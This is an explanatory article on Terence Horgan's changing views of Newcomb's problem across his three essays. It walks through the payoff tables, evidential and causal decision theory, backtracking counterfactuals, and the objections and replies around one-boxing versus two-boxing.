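# Terence Horgan's Later View of Newcomb's Problem in Essays on Paradoxes

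## What is Newcomb's problem, and which of Horgan's essays deal with it?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A person faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. The person knows all of this except the forecast, and nothing they do now can change what is in the box.

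William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised Newcomb's problem around 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969, in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Terence Horgan, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, defended one-boxing in 1981, decided in 1985 that the dispute was a stalemate, and concluded in a later essay that the problem brings two genuine norms of practical rationality into conflict. His book *Essays on Paradoxes* contains all three papers.

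### The payoffs and the predictor

Two acts and two possible states of the opaque box give four outcomes.

| | Opaque box full (predictor expected one-boxing) | Opaque box empty (predictor expected two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The player gets $1,000,000 or $1,000 if the predictor was right, and $0 or $1,001,000 if the predictor was wrong.

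Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original, and that making one transparent simplifies the exposition without changing the problem's structure. How the predictor works matters more. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner handed his March 1974 *Scientific American* column to Nozick, who suggested imagining the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of our brains and is checking a theory of terrestrial psychology. (Nozick also allowed that the predictor might be God.) In the graduate-student version, the forecast rests on facts about the chooser before the choice, with no trapdoor under the box and no signal from the future. Nozick also specified that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor expects the chooser to decide by some random event, such as a coin toss.

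Horgan treats two versions of Newcomb's problem, which differ in whether the chooser is certain that the prediction is correct. In the limit case, the chooser knows "that I will act in the manner predicted", and in the standard case, the chooser knows only that this is "extremely probable". The blogger thiagovscoelho (2025) quotes these premises in *Against Newcomb* from page 47 of Horgan's book. Horgan requires this knowledge to be "act-independent", meaning that it does not rest on evidence about which act the chooser will perform. Nozick's version is a standard case because his phrase was "almost certainly".

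### Nozick's two arguments

Nozick set out an argument for each choice. The expected-utility argument favours taking only the opaque box. If I take both boxes, the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty, so I will almost certainly get $1,000. If I take only the opaque box, the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen that, and I will almost certainly get $1,000,000.

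The dominance argument favours taking both boxes. The predictor has already acted, and the million is either in the opaque box or not. If it is there, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box brings $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both brings $1,000 and taking only the opaque box brings nothing. Either way, I get $1,000 more by taking both. Dominance is the principle that one should choose an act that does better than its rival in every relevant state, and two-boxing appears to be such an act.

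Nozick wrote in Gardner's column that both arguments are powerful and that the task is to explain why one of them is defective. Repeating the other argument more loudly does not explain this. He also corrected the common misreading that two-boxers hope to outwit the predictor. A two-boxer who reasons by dominance fully expects the opaque box to be empty and still thinks it best to take both boxes.

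The dominance argument depends on which possibilities count as "relevant." The table above sorts them by what is in the opaque box. One can also sort them by whether there is a match, meaning that the chooser acts as predicted.

| | Match | No match |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The outcomes are the same four, but neither act now dominates, because one-boxing does better if there is a match and two-boxing does better if there is not. Since a match is very probable whichever act the chooser performs, this table makes one-boxing look like the obvious choice. The chooser therefore needs a reason to prefer one table to the other.

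In 1969 Nozick considered a rule for when to use dominance reasoning. The rule allows it only when the probabilities of the states are the same whichever act one performs. Otherwise, one weights the outcomes by the probability of each state given the act. The rule handles ordinary mistakes well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who does not study because she reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. She ignores the fact that studying makes a pass more likely. The rule also excludes dominance reasoning for the full-or-empty table, because a full box is far more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

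Nozick still rejected the rule because of a case about inheritance. A man knows that either S or T is his father. S carried a gene that kills its bearers in their thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship; T did not. The man would enjoy an academic career somewhat more than one in professional baseball, whether or not he has the gene. But choosing the academic career would be evidence that S is his father, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's paternity was settled long ago, and a baseball career does nothing to protect him. The probability of the state varies with the act, yet dominance still seems the right guide. Nozick inferred that what matters is whether the act influences the state, not just whether it changes our estimate of the state.

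The inheritance case is less clear-cut than it looks. As Nozick admitted, a man who already prefers the academic life gets about as much evidence of the gene from that preference as he would from the choice itself. Nozick also warned against forcing a decision in a hard case merely by placing an easy one next to it. Whoever offers the parallel must explain why the hard case is harder, and the explanation must not give a reason for deciding the two differently. The inheritance case is a serious problem for the simple rule, but it does not by itself establish that the person in front of the boxes should take both.

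The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents a further argument for two-boxing. It involves a friend who helped to fill the boxes, knows what is inside, and has agreed to signal which choice would pay you more. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. You therefore know what she would advise before she signals, and would know it even if she did not exist. A one-boxer has to explain why it is rational to act against the advice of somebody who wants you to have as much money as possible and knows strictly more than you do. One-boxers usually answer that the people who ignored such advice almost always left with a million.

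### Two ways of computing expected utility

Decision theorists have since framed the dispute as one between two formulas for expected utility. Both camps define an act's expected utility as the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability, but they disagree about which probability to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each state given that the agent performs the act. For an act A and two states S1 and S2, with u standing for the value of an outcome:

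EDT: V(A) = P(S1 given A) × u(A and S1) + P(S2 given A) × u(A and S2)

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds fixed whatever the agent cannot affect. In the version due to the philosopher David Lewis, each state is a full hypothesis about which of the agent's concerns the act can causally influence, and in what way, and the probability of such a hypothesis is the same for every act:

CDT: U(A) = P(S1) × u(A and S1) + P(S2) × u(A and S2)

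Robert Stalnaker proposed an earlier version in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978. It uses counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be the case if something were so. Each outcome is weighted by the probability that the state would obtain if the agent performed the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the choice does not cause the prediction, so the probability that the predictor would have forecast one-boxing if I took one box is the same as the probability that the predictor did forecast one-boxing. Both versions then recommend the same choice about the boxes. In his 1981 paper, Horgan disputes that reading of the counterfactuals.

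Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever act the chooser performs, and let value equal dollars. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) does the evidential sum for these figures:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

EDT favours one box by $979,000. For CDT the 99% is beside the point. Let q be the chooser's probability that the opaque box is full:

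One box: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $0 = q × $1,000,000

Both boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever q is. This is the dominance argument again, in the form of a sum.

EDT recommends one-boxing even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If the predictor's accuracy is p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000. One-boxing is therefore worth more when 2,000,000 × p is greater than 1,001,000, or p is greater than 0.5005.

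| Accuracy | EDT: one box | EDT: both boxes | CDT: lead of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | $1,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 |
| 100% (limit case) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The threshold is so low because the visible prize is much smaller than the hidden one. If the transparent box held $500,000, the threshold would rise to 0.75. The threshold also depends on treating each extra dollar as equally valuable, as Nozick noted when readers sent him the 0.5005 figure.

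"Accuracy" is also ambiguous, a point Schmidtz and Wright credit to the philosopher Isaac Levi. A record of 99% could mean that 99% of one-boxers had been correctly forecast, or that 99% of the people forecast to one-box went on to do so, and neither figure entails the other. If the predictor expects only 100 of 10,000 players to one-box, and 99% of its forecasts of each kind come true, then 99 of those 100 take one box, but so do 99 of the other 9,900. Half of all one-boxers therefore find the opaque box empty. EDT still favours one box easily, at $500,000 against about $1,100, but the expected prize has nearly halved, although 99% of the forecasts were right. The usual calculations, including those above, take accuracy to mean the probability of a correct forecast given the act.

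In the limit case, shown in the bottom row of the table, the chooser is certain not to get $1,001,000, yet the CDT sum still gives that outcome the weight q. Some one-boxers conclude from the certainty that the choice is simply between a million and a thousand. Causal theorists do not consider the weighting a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Howard Sobel, replies that certainty does not change the character of the problem, because a one-boxer is sure to get the million but would still have done better by taking both boxes. All of Horgan's work on the problem deals with whether a chooser may disregard outcomes that are certain not to happen or must keep them in the comparison.

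Nozick reported in 1969 that nearly everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they "seem to divide almost evenly" on what it was (quoted in Spencer's review of *Newcomb's Problem*). In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 31% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned towards one box, 39% two boxes, and 31% gave some other answer (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). Support for two boxes was much higher among the 48 decision theorists, at 73%, with 21% for one box (*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online breakdown of the data). Readers of *Scientific American* had earlier favoured one box, with 89 of the first 148 letters about the puzzle for one box and 37 for both.

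### Horgan's three essays

Horgan works mainly in the philosophy of mind, metaethics, epistemology and the philosophy of language, and paradoxes have been a sideline of his for decades. The first part of *Essays on Paradoxes* (Horgan 2017) covers Newcomb's problem, and later parts cover the Monty Hall problem, the two-envelope paradox, the sorites paradox, Sleeping Beauty and epistemic probability.

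| Chapter | First published | Pages in the book |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem" | *Journal of Philosophy* 78 (1981), 331–56 | 11–34 |
| 2. "Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate" | Campbell and Sowden (eds.), *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation* (1985), 223–34 | 35–45 |
| 3. "Newcomb's Problem Revisited" | *The Harvard Review of Philosophy* 22 (2015), 4–15 | 46–59 |

The 1985 collection also reprinted the 1981 paper, so it contains both Horgan's defence of one-boxing and his claim that the debate is a stalemate. The defence is better known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 1981 paper when it lists Horgan among the philosophers who promote one-boxing.

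The third essay, which reopened the question, first appeared in *The Harvard Review of Philosophy* in the fall of 2015, thirty years after the stalemate paper. Horgan's book reprints it with additions, although the publisher's description counts an essay on Newcomb's problem among three "new essays". The publisher released the book on 8 December 2016, with 2017 on the title page.

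## How did Horgan argue for one box in 1981, and why did he find a stalemate in 1985?

In 1981, Horgan defended one-boxing with an argument about counterfactuals. Suppose a person is about to open only the opaque box and is sure that the million is inside. On one reading, this person would get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, because the million is already there. On another, they would get $1,000, because the predictor would have foreseen the choice and left the opaque box empty. Horgan argued that a person facing the boxes should reason with the second reading.

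### Lewis's two ways of reading a counterfactual

Horgan built on the work of David Lewis, who was a two-boxer. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) describes two friends, Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask so soon after a quarrel. So if he asked today, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is generous by nature, would help. Each argument is persuasive while one follows it, but they reach opposite conclusions about whether Jack would help.

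Lewis explained this by saying that counterfactuals are vague, and that people resolve the vagueness differently in different contexts. Under the standard resolution, the past stays as it was, so Jim somehow overcomes his pride and asks in spite of the quarrel, and Jack refuses. Under a backtracking resolution, the past changes to fit the supposition, so there was no quarrel. Lewis thought that we use the standard resolution by default. He thought we backtrack when somebody offers an argument that needs it, largely out of conversational charity, and soon return to the standard resolution.

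Possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have gone, make the contrast more exact. "If A were so, C would be so" is true when, among the worlds where A holds, C holds in those most similar to the actual world. The two resolutions rank worlds differently for similarity. The standard one ranks worlds higher if they share our history until shortly before the supposed event, and in Newcomb's problem that history includes the forecast and the filling of the box. A backtracking one can rank worlds higher if the predictor is right in them, even if their history differs a little from ours.

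| What actually happens | Other act | Standard resolution | Backtracking resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing, $1,000,000 | Two-boxing | would bring $1,001,000 | would bring $1,000 |
| Two-boxing, $1,000 | One-boxing | would bring $0 | would bring $1,000,000 |

Lewis did not count Newcomb's problem among the contexts that call for backtracking. According to Craig's *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987), the essential point for Lewis was that nothing the chooser does now causally affects whether the million is there.

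### The 1981 argument

The philosopher of religion William Lane Craig wanted to show that God's foreknowledge leaves room for free choice, and he found an ally in Horgan. Horgan's 1981 argument, as Craig reports it, runs roughly as follows.

1. The chooser is virtually certain that the forecast matches the coming choice, whichever choice that is.
2. The chooser is therefore virtually certain that the actual world is not one in which the predictor errs.
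3. This certainty does not rest on any belief about which act the chooser will perform, so worlds in which the predictor errs are irrelevant to the decision.
4. The chooser should therefore use the resolution on which the closest one-boxing world and the closest two-boxing world both contain a correct forecast, which is the backtracking one.
5. Under that resolution, one-boxing would bring $1,000,000 and two-boxing would bring $1,000.

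The condition in step 3 is essential. A person on a roof may be virtually certain that they will not jump, but it would be absurd for them to ignore what would happen if they did. Their certainty comes from a belief about what they are going to do. The chooser's certainty about the predictor comes from the predictor's record, and it would survive complete ignorance of the coming choice. (Horgan's later term for this is act-independent knowledge.)

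Horgan called this a meta-level argument because it concerns which resolution to adopt, not directly which boxes to take. He thought two-boxers had nothing comparable. They can insist that the opaque box is either full or empty and that taking both would bring $1,000 more in either case. But in saying "would," they already assume the standard resolution.

Horgan also questioned why only causal dependence should matter. He agreed that the act does not cause the state of the opaque box, but added that "another kind of dependence relation obtains" that is at least as important and seems to take precedence in the limit case, where the chooser is certain that the forecast is correct. In that case, the state of the box depends logically on the act. The forecast matches the act, and the predictor filled the box if and only if it forecast one-boxing, so the opaque box is full if I take only that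 box and empty if I take both. Functional decision theory later gave a similar idea a central role.

The deduction is valid, but it works just as well in the other direction, since given a match, a full box implies that I take one box. This kind of logical dependence gives no more reason to say that the contents depend on the choice than that the choice depends on the contents. A two-boxer can also question whether the deduction may use the premise about a match. As Lewis pointed out, when we reason from a supposition we may not use everything we know, since some of it would be false if the supposition were true. The match is partly a fact about the act, so if I am in fact going to take one box, then under the standard resolution the match would no longer hold if I took both. Horgan's point about logical dependence therefore needs the meta-level argument to support it.

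### One formula, two answers

The choice of resolution also decides what a well-known version of causal decision theory recommends. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a reprint of their 1978 paper, start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. In symbols, with P(if A, S) for the probability that S would obtain if the agent did A, their formula is:

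U(A) = P(if A, S1) × u(A and S1) + P(if A, S2) × u(A and S2)

In the limit case, the answer depends on the resolution. Under the standard one, the contents would be the same whichever act the chooser performed, so the formula gives the familiar CDT result, with two-boxing $1,000 ahead. Under the backtracking resolution, the box would certainly be full if the chooser took one box and certainly empty if the chooser took both:

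One box: 1 × $1,000,000 + 0 × $0 = $1,000,000

Both boxes: 0 × $1,001,000 + 1 × $1,000 = $1,000

So a one-boxer can accept Gibbard and Harper's formula, though Gibbard and Harper themselves recommended two boxes and kept to the standard resolution even for a predictor who is always right. *Two-boxing is irrational*, a defence of one-boxing, doubts that English conditionals work this way. If a man who is obsessive about his eight hours of sleep got up at eight, it is natural to say that he would have gone to bed earlier if he had got up at six. But the paper also accepts that Gibbard and Harper may stipulate what their conditionals mean. English usage therefore won't settle which resolution to use, and it is better to ask, as Horgan does, which one suits a decision.

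Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argued that the predictor's reliability is enough to make the counterfactuals backtrack. The chooser is confident that the forecast is right. It is hard to see what that confidence could rest on if the chooser also believed that the predictor is wrong in many nearby possible worlds, since any of those worlds could, for all the chooser knows, be the actual one. Dorst therefore supposed that the predictor is right in all the nearby worlds. The box is then full in the closest one-boxing world and empty in the closest two-boxing world, so Gibbard and Harper's formula recommends one box, as EDT does. Dorst worked this out for a perfectly reliable predictor and thought it plausible for a very reliable one.

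Gibbard and Harper had derived two-boxing from a definition of causal independence. They defined a state as causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would obtain given one act exactly when it would obtain given the other. Dorst gives a counterexample. If I go to the zoo today, then a year ago I was one year away from going to the zoo, but if I stay at home, I was not. The definition therefore implies that a fact about last year causally depends on what I do today, which is absurd. Dorst concluded that decision theorists must either stop using counterfactuals to define causal decision theory or admit that one-boxing is sometimes rational. He leaned towards one-boxing without arguing for it.

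The zoo example counts against the definition as it stands, but it does not carry over easily to the boxes. Lewis claimed independence from the present only for statements entirely about the past. "I was one year away from going to the zoo" is partly about today, whereas "there is a million in the box" is not. A causal theorist can also resist the step about nearby worlds. Under the standard resolution, the closest world in which I act differently departs from actual history only shortly before the act, after the predictor has made its prediction. A predictor could be right in every world without such a late departure and still be wrong in that one. Dorst shows that the formula needs an explicit rule for resolving counterfactuals, but it does not follow that the rule has to be backtracking.

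### Horgan's replies to Levi and Eells

By 1985 Horgan had two published objections to answer. Isaac Levi accused him of confusing two senses of a predictor's accuracy, the share of forecasts that come true and the share of each group, one-boxers and two-boxers, whom the predictor forecast correctly. Horgan conceded that the usual statement of the problem guarantees only the first. As Craig reports, he replied that he had always assumed that nearly all past one-boxers got the million, that nearly all past two-boxers got $1,000, and that the chooser knows this. If that was not already part of the problem, he wrote, "I hereby stipulate that the conditions are included". The stipulation hardly weakens his position, because in Nozick's own presentation the earlier one-boxers left rich and the earlier two-boxers left with $1,000.

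Ellery Eells made the more serious charge, that Horgan's argument is circular. Horgan says that the chooser's certainty of a match is independent of the choice. If "independent" means that there would be a match whichever act the chooser performed, he has assumed backtracking in order to defend it. Horgan replied that he meant that the chooser's grounds for expecting a match include no premise about which act is coming or how probable it is, which can be said without using a counterfactual. This reply clears him of circularity, but a two-boxer can still deny that knowledge with such grounds ought to determine which possibilities count as relevant.

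Eells also tried to give two-boxers a meta-level argument of their own. He proposed a resolution on which the closest world where I act differently differs from ours only in what the act causes. Taking one box could then put a million in an empty box only by backward causation, which we have good reason to rule out. Horgan objected that Eells had restated the two-boxer's position without defending it, because the dispute is about whether only causal differences count.

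### What is in the chooser's power?

Horgan then tried to argue without counterfactuals, from what the chooser has the power to achieve. For the limit case, he found an argument on each side (pages 42 and 43 of the book).

The two-boxer restates the dominance argument in terms of what I have the power to get. The contents of the opaque box limit this, but whether that box is full or empty, I get the best outcome in my power by taking both boxes.

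The one-boxer argues that the chooser knows she will either take both boxes and get $1,000 or take one and get $1,000,000. She can infer this without assuming which act she will perform, so, on this argument, she lacks the power to falsify the forecast. But she does have the power to perform either act. She can therefore get $1,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking one, so she should take one.

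| | Two-boxer, if the box is full | Two-boxer, if the box is empty | One-boxer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In my power by one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| In my power by two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The two-boxer thinks the chooser has no power over the contents of the box but could upset the match between forecast and choice. The one-boxer thinks the chooser has no power to upset the match but does have the power to make either choice, and so to have the box be full or empty, although the chooser causes neither. Each can point to a weak step in the other's argument. The one-boxer infers "I cannot falsify the forecast" from "I will not", but people often know that they will not do something they could do. Craig relies on this distinction to defend free will, arguing that if God foreknows my choice, it follows that I shall not choose otherwise, "not that I could not".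 The two-boxer counts $1,001,000 as possibly within the chooser's power while being certain that the chooser will not get it, whatever the choice. Horgan saw no way to show that either notion of power is the right one.

The philosopher John Martin Fischer later used the two-boxer's notion of power to argue that backtracking is beside the point. Fischer (2001), in *Newcomb's problem: a reply to Carlson*, restates an argument from his 1994 book *The Metaphysics of Free Will*. I can only bring about worlds that continue the actual past, and only those worlds give me reasons to act. If there is a million in the box, every world I can bring about has that million in its past, and I do $1,000 better in the one where I take both boxes. The same holds if the box is empty. A two-boxer can therefore accept that if I took both boxes the predictor would have left the opaque box empty, and take both all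 the same. (Fischer restricts this to a predictor who is in fact always right. If the predictor could not be wrong, he recommends one box.)

Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, replied that the combination is incoherent. Suppose that I can take one box and can also take both, and that the backtracking counterfactuals are true. If I can perform an act, and a certain world would be actual if I performed it, then surely I can make that world actual. So I can make actual either a world in which the box is full or one in which it is empty, but Fischer allows me only one of the two.

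Fischer denied that a world is within my reach merely because it would be actual if I acted in a certain way. He imagined having a horror of snakes caused by a childhood trauma. If he picked up a snake now, that would show that the trauma had never happened, but it does not follow that he can now reach a world without the trauma. This example does not answer Carlson, because Fischer's snake-hater cannot pick up the snake, whereas both men agree that the chooser in Newcomb's problem can take either one box or two. There Fischer has to make the odder claim that I can do something even though the world that would result is out of my reach. Perhaps a two-boxer can accept that, but its only support is the principle that I can reach no world with a different past, and the one-boxer rejects that principle.

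### The condemned prisoner

Horgan ended the 1985 paper with a case meant to make the one-boxer's notion of power more vivid (page 45). You are a hungry prisoner who will die tomorrow. One box holds a delicious meal, which you may eat if you take both boxes. If the predictor expected you to take only the other box, that box holds a note that will make the authorities release you. Otherwise it is empty. You are completely certain that the forecast is correct, so if you take both boxes you eat knowing that you will die, and if you take only the second you go hungry knowing that you will live.

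Horgan thought you would strongly tend to see your fate as yours to choose. He guessed that most two-boxers would "swallow hard and choose one box", then grumble about the good meal they had irrationally passed up.

That is a guess about behaviour, and the case adds no premise to the earlier arguments. The note is either in the box or not, and a guard who had looked inside and wished you well would tell you to eat. Raising the stakes from a million dollars to a life makes this advice harder to follow but doesn't change whether it is sound. A two-boxer who took one box in terror could consistently call it a failure of nerve. Still, the case suggests that people really use the one-boxer's notion of power, including people whose theory rejects it, so a two-boxer cannot easily dismiss it as invented for the puzzle.

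### What the stalemate concedes

Horgan called the debate a "hopeless stalemate". He had asked two-boxers for a reason to use the standard resolution that does not itself rely on counterfactuals. As Craig explains it, Horgan conceded that they can decline to give one. They can admit that their principle for choosing a resolution amounts to the claim that one ought to take both boxes, and accept both the principle and the claim without contradicting anything else they believe.

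Horgan gave up the claim that his meta-level argument should compel someone who does not already share its starting point. He did not retract the argument, grant that two-boxers have an equally good one, or say that the two choices are equally rational.

Craig thought that this conceded too much. The dispute is about how to resolve counterfactuals, so it seems reasonable to demand that everyone, including two-boxers, give an answer that does not presuppose a resolution. Craig found support for this demand in Horgan's own example of a chooser whose two-boxing leads to death, since those who reject the demand may end up with a ruinous principle that has no independent support. He added that a position can avoid circularity and still be false.

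Horgan is right that consistency is a weak requirement, but the demand for a justification without counterfactuals is less neutral than it looks. Gibbard and Harper think rational deliberation consists in asking what would happen if one performed each act, so such a justification would leave out what they think matters. The appeal to ruinous results has the same weakness. Lewis had already answered the taunt that two-boxers end up poor by saying that the predictor reserves the riches for the irrational.

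*Two-boxing is irrational* makes a similar but more precise demand. An aim that can be stated only with a counterfactual, such as "to get more than I would by taking one box", justifies an act only if it leads to an aim that can be stated without one. In the paper's example, a businessman wants to earn more than his rival would have earned in his place. He believes that the rival would have made $1 million, so he acquires the plain aim of making more than $1 million, which rules out an easy deal worth $900,000. Someone who has decided to take both boxes believes that the opaque box is empty and that one-boxing would therefore bring nothing. The corresponding plain aim is to get more than nothing, but this gives them no reason to prefer both boxes, because they still cannot deny that they will get more than nothing if they take one. The paper acknowledges that a two-boxer can avoid this conclusion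 by rejecting the principle and insisting that they care only about getting more than one-boxing would bring.

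## What does "Newcomb's Problem Revisited" argue?

In "Newcomb's Problem Revisited", Horgan argues for one-boxing without relying on what would happen if the chooser acted differently. He rests the argument only on an idea he keeps from 1981, the chooser's act-independent knowledge that the prediction matches the choice. However, he concludes that practical rationality makes two demands on the chooser and that nobody facing the boxes can meet both, so the essay does not fully vindicate one-boxing.

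### Act-independent knowledge

The definition that thiagovscoelho quotes from page 46 of Horgan's book requires only that the knowledge not depend on evidence about which act the chooser will perform, so the knowledge can still be about the act. For example, I can learn from the predictor's record that I will act as predicted, without any evidence about which act that will be.

Two imaginary forecasters show what the restriction excludes. Suppose that 99% of players take both boxes and that a lazy forecaster predicts two-boxing for everyone. This forecaster is right 99% of the time, so I can be 99% confident that the prediction about me matches my choice. But my confidence rests entirely on evidence that I will take both boxes, as almost everyone does, and the forecaster has been wrong about every one-boxer. A skilled forecaster who has been right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers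 gives me the same confidence even if I have no idea what I will do, so only the skilled forecaster gives me act-independent knowledge.

Horgan makes such knowledge a premise of both versions of the problem. For the limit case, the argument then runs roughly as follows.

1. I know, without relying on evidence about my act, that I will act as predicted.
2. I may therefore disregard the outcomes that require a mismatch, which are $1,001,000 and $0.
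3. The outcomes that remain are $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both.
4. So I should take one box.

These steps contain no "would" and no claim about what is in my power, so a two-boxer can't object, as two-boxers did in the earlier debates, that they presuppose a backtracking resolution or the one-boxer's notion of power. The disagreement is now about step 2. As thiagovscoelho reads the essay, Horgan claims only that a rational chooser may disregard the mismatches, and finds he can't claim that a rational chooser must.

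In the standard case, the chooser has to weigh the outcomes in which the predictor is wrong, because they are very improbable but still possible.

### Weighing a match against a mismatch

Let r be the probability of a match, and suppose it is the same whichever act the chooser performs. If the possibilities are sorted into match and mismatch, the arithmetic is the same as in the evidential calculation, with r in place of the predictor's accuracy, so one-boxing has the higher expected value if r is more than 0.5005. Schmidtz and Wright explain that in the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, each column of a decision table has the same probability whatever the agent does. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey later changed the theory to let a column's probability vary with the act. One-boxers usually need Jeffrey's version, but with the columns "match" and "mismatch" they can use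 Savage's, because each column's probability is the same for both acts.

Dominance reasoning gives no answer with these columns. Nozick considered them in 1969, and many readers who wrote to Gardner about the puzzle proposed them again. The readers relied on the rule that dominance reasoning requires states whose probabilities do not vary with the act. Nozick had rejected that rule because of the inheritance case.

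### The causalist's reply

A causal theorist will say that a match is the wrong kind of thing to head a column. The contents of the opaque box are already fixed, and given those contents, the act determines whether there is a match.

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | match, $1,000,000 | mismatch, $1,001,000 |
| Opaque box empty | mismatch, $0 | match, $1,000 |

Suppose the chooser thinks it 80% likely that the box is full. With the contents held fixed, taking one box has an 80% chance of producing a match, and taking both has a 20% chance. Two-boxing is then worth 0.2 × $1,000 + 0.8 × $1,001,000 = $801,000, and one-boxing is worth $800,000, so two-boxing is again $1,000 ahead. On this calculation, the two acts are equally likely to produce a match only if the chooser thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty, and even then two-boxing is $1,000 ahead.

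Schmidtz and Wright make a similar complaint about the prisoner's dilemma, in which two partners must each cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. If one redraws the table with the columns "my partner plays like me" and "my partner plays unlike me", defecting no longer appears to dominate. They call the redrawn table "somehow a mistake, although it is not transparently so", because it hides the fact that defecting dominates.

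Another of Schmidtz and Wright's examples shows that a table is not mistaken just because dominance disappears from it. Suppose I enjoy smoking but don't know whether it causes cancer or whether one gene causes both the cancer and the urge to smoke. If I sort the possibilities by whether I will get cancer, smoking dominates, since I enjoy it either way. If I sort them by whether smoking causes cancer, it doesn't dominate. Schmidtz and Wright prefer the second table because my choice cannot affect whether smoking causes cancer. In Newcomb's problem, however, my choice between the boxes does affect whether there is a match.

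The causalist's reply succeeds if the columns of a table must be things the chooser cannot influence. Horgan's premise about the match meets a different requirement, that the chooser's evidence for the column should not depend on the act. "Full or empty" meets the causal requirement but not the evidential one, and "match or mismatch" does the reverse. The causalist has identified the point of disagreement, but has not yet given the one-boxer a reason to think that influence matters.

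Schmidtz and Wright say that they would take one box if all they knew for sure was that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers about $100,000, but that they would take both if the opaque box became transparent. Horgan's argument also applies only when the chooser cannot see the contents. If I can see the million and I disregard every mismatch, the only outcome left is the one in which I take one box, so the argument has nothing to compare it with and gives no advice. A two-boxer will find this limit suspicious, since the chooser knows beforehand that, whatever is in the box, seeing it would favour taking both.

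### Can anyone know of a match without knowing the act?

The blogger thiagovscoelho considers Horgan's the best account of what Newcomb's problem is about, and concludes from it that no rational person could believe they were facing the problem. The blogger argues that a person can know they will act as predicted only by inferring it from the premises that the predictor predicted a certain act and that they will perform that act. Because the second premise depends on evidence about the act, act-independent knowledge that the act will match the prediction is impossible.

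But people often know that two things agree without knowing what either one is. If two station clocks have shown the same time whenever I have looked, I can be confident that they agree now without knowing the time. A predictor's record can likewise support belief in a match, so the inference from the two premises is not the only way to learn of one.

In the second stage of the objection, the blogger grants that a law or mechanism could connect the causes of the forecast with the causes of the act, and then poses a dilemma. If the mechanism fixes the act regardless of the chooser's deliberation, the chooser has no decision to make. If deliberation does determine the act, a chooser who takes this into account can no longer have act-independent knowledge of a match between forecast and act.

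The second half of the dilemma does not follow. The earlier players also deliberated over the same payoffs, and the predictor foresaw where their deliberation would lead. Their record is therefore evidence about people who deliberate, which is what a deliberating chooser needs. An act can depend on deliberation and still be predictable, as when a cautious diner thinks hard about the menu and then orders the usual. In thirteen of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American*, readers claimed that the problem's conditions were impossible or inconsistent, in some cases because predictable decisions would not be free and so would not be choices. Nozick replied in Gardner's column that this is hard to maintain, because "it appears to be the choices that are predicted".

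According to thiagovscoelho, one can always fool a predictor in real life by feinting first and then taking both boxes. Some of Gardner's readers likewise planned to do their best to decide on one box while the predictor was watching, and hoped to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick thought they gave the predictor "too little credit". If the predictor's record includes people who tried this and were caught, it also applies to the next person who tries it. Otherwise, that person has less reason to trust the record and may not be in Newcomb's problem at all.

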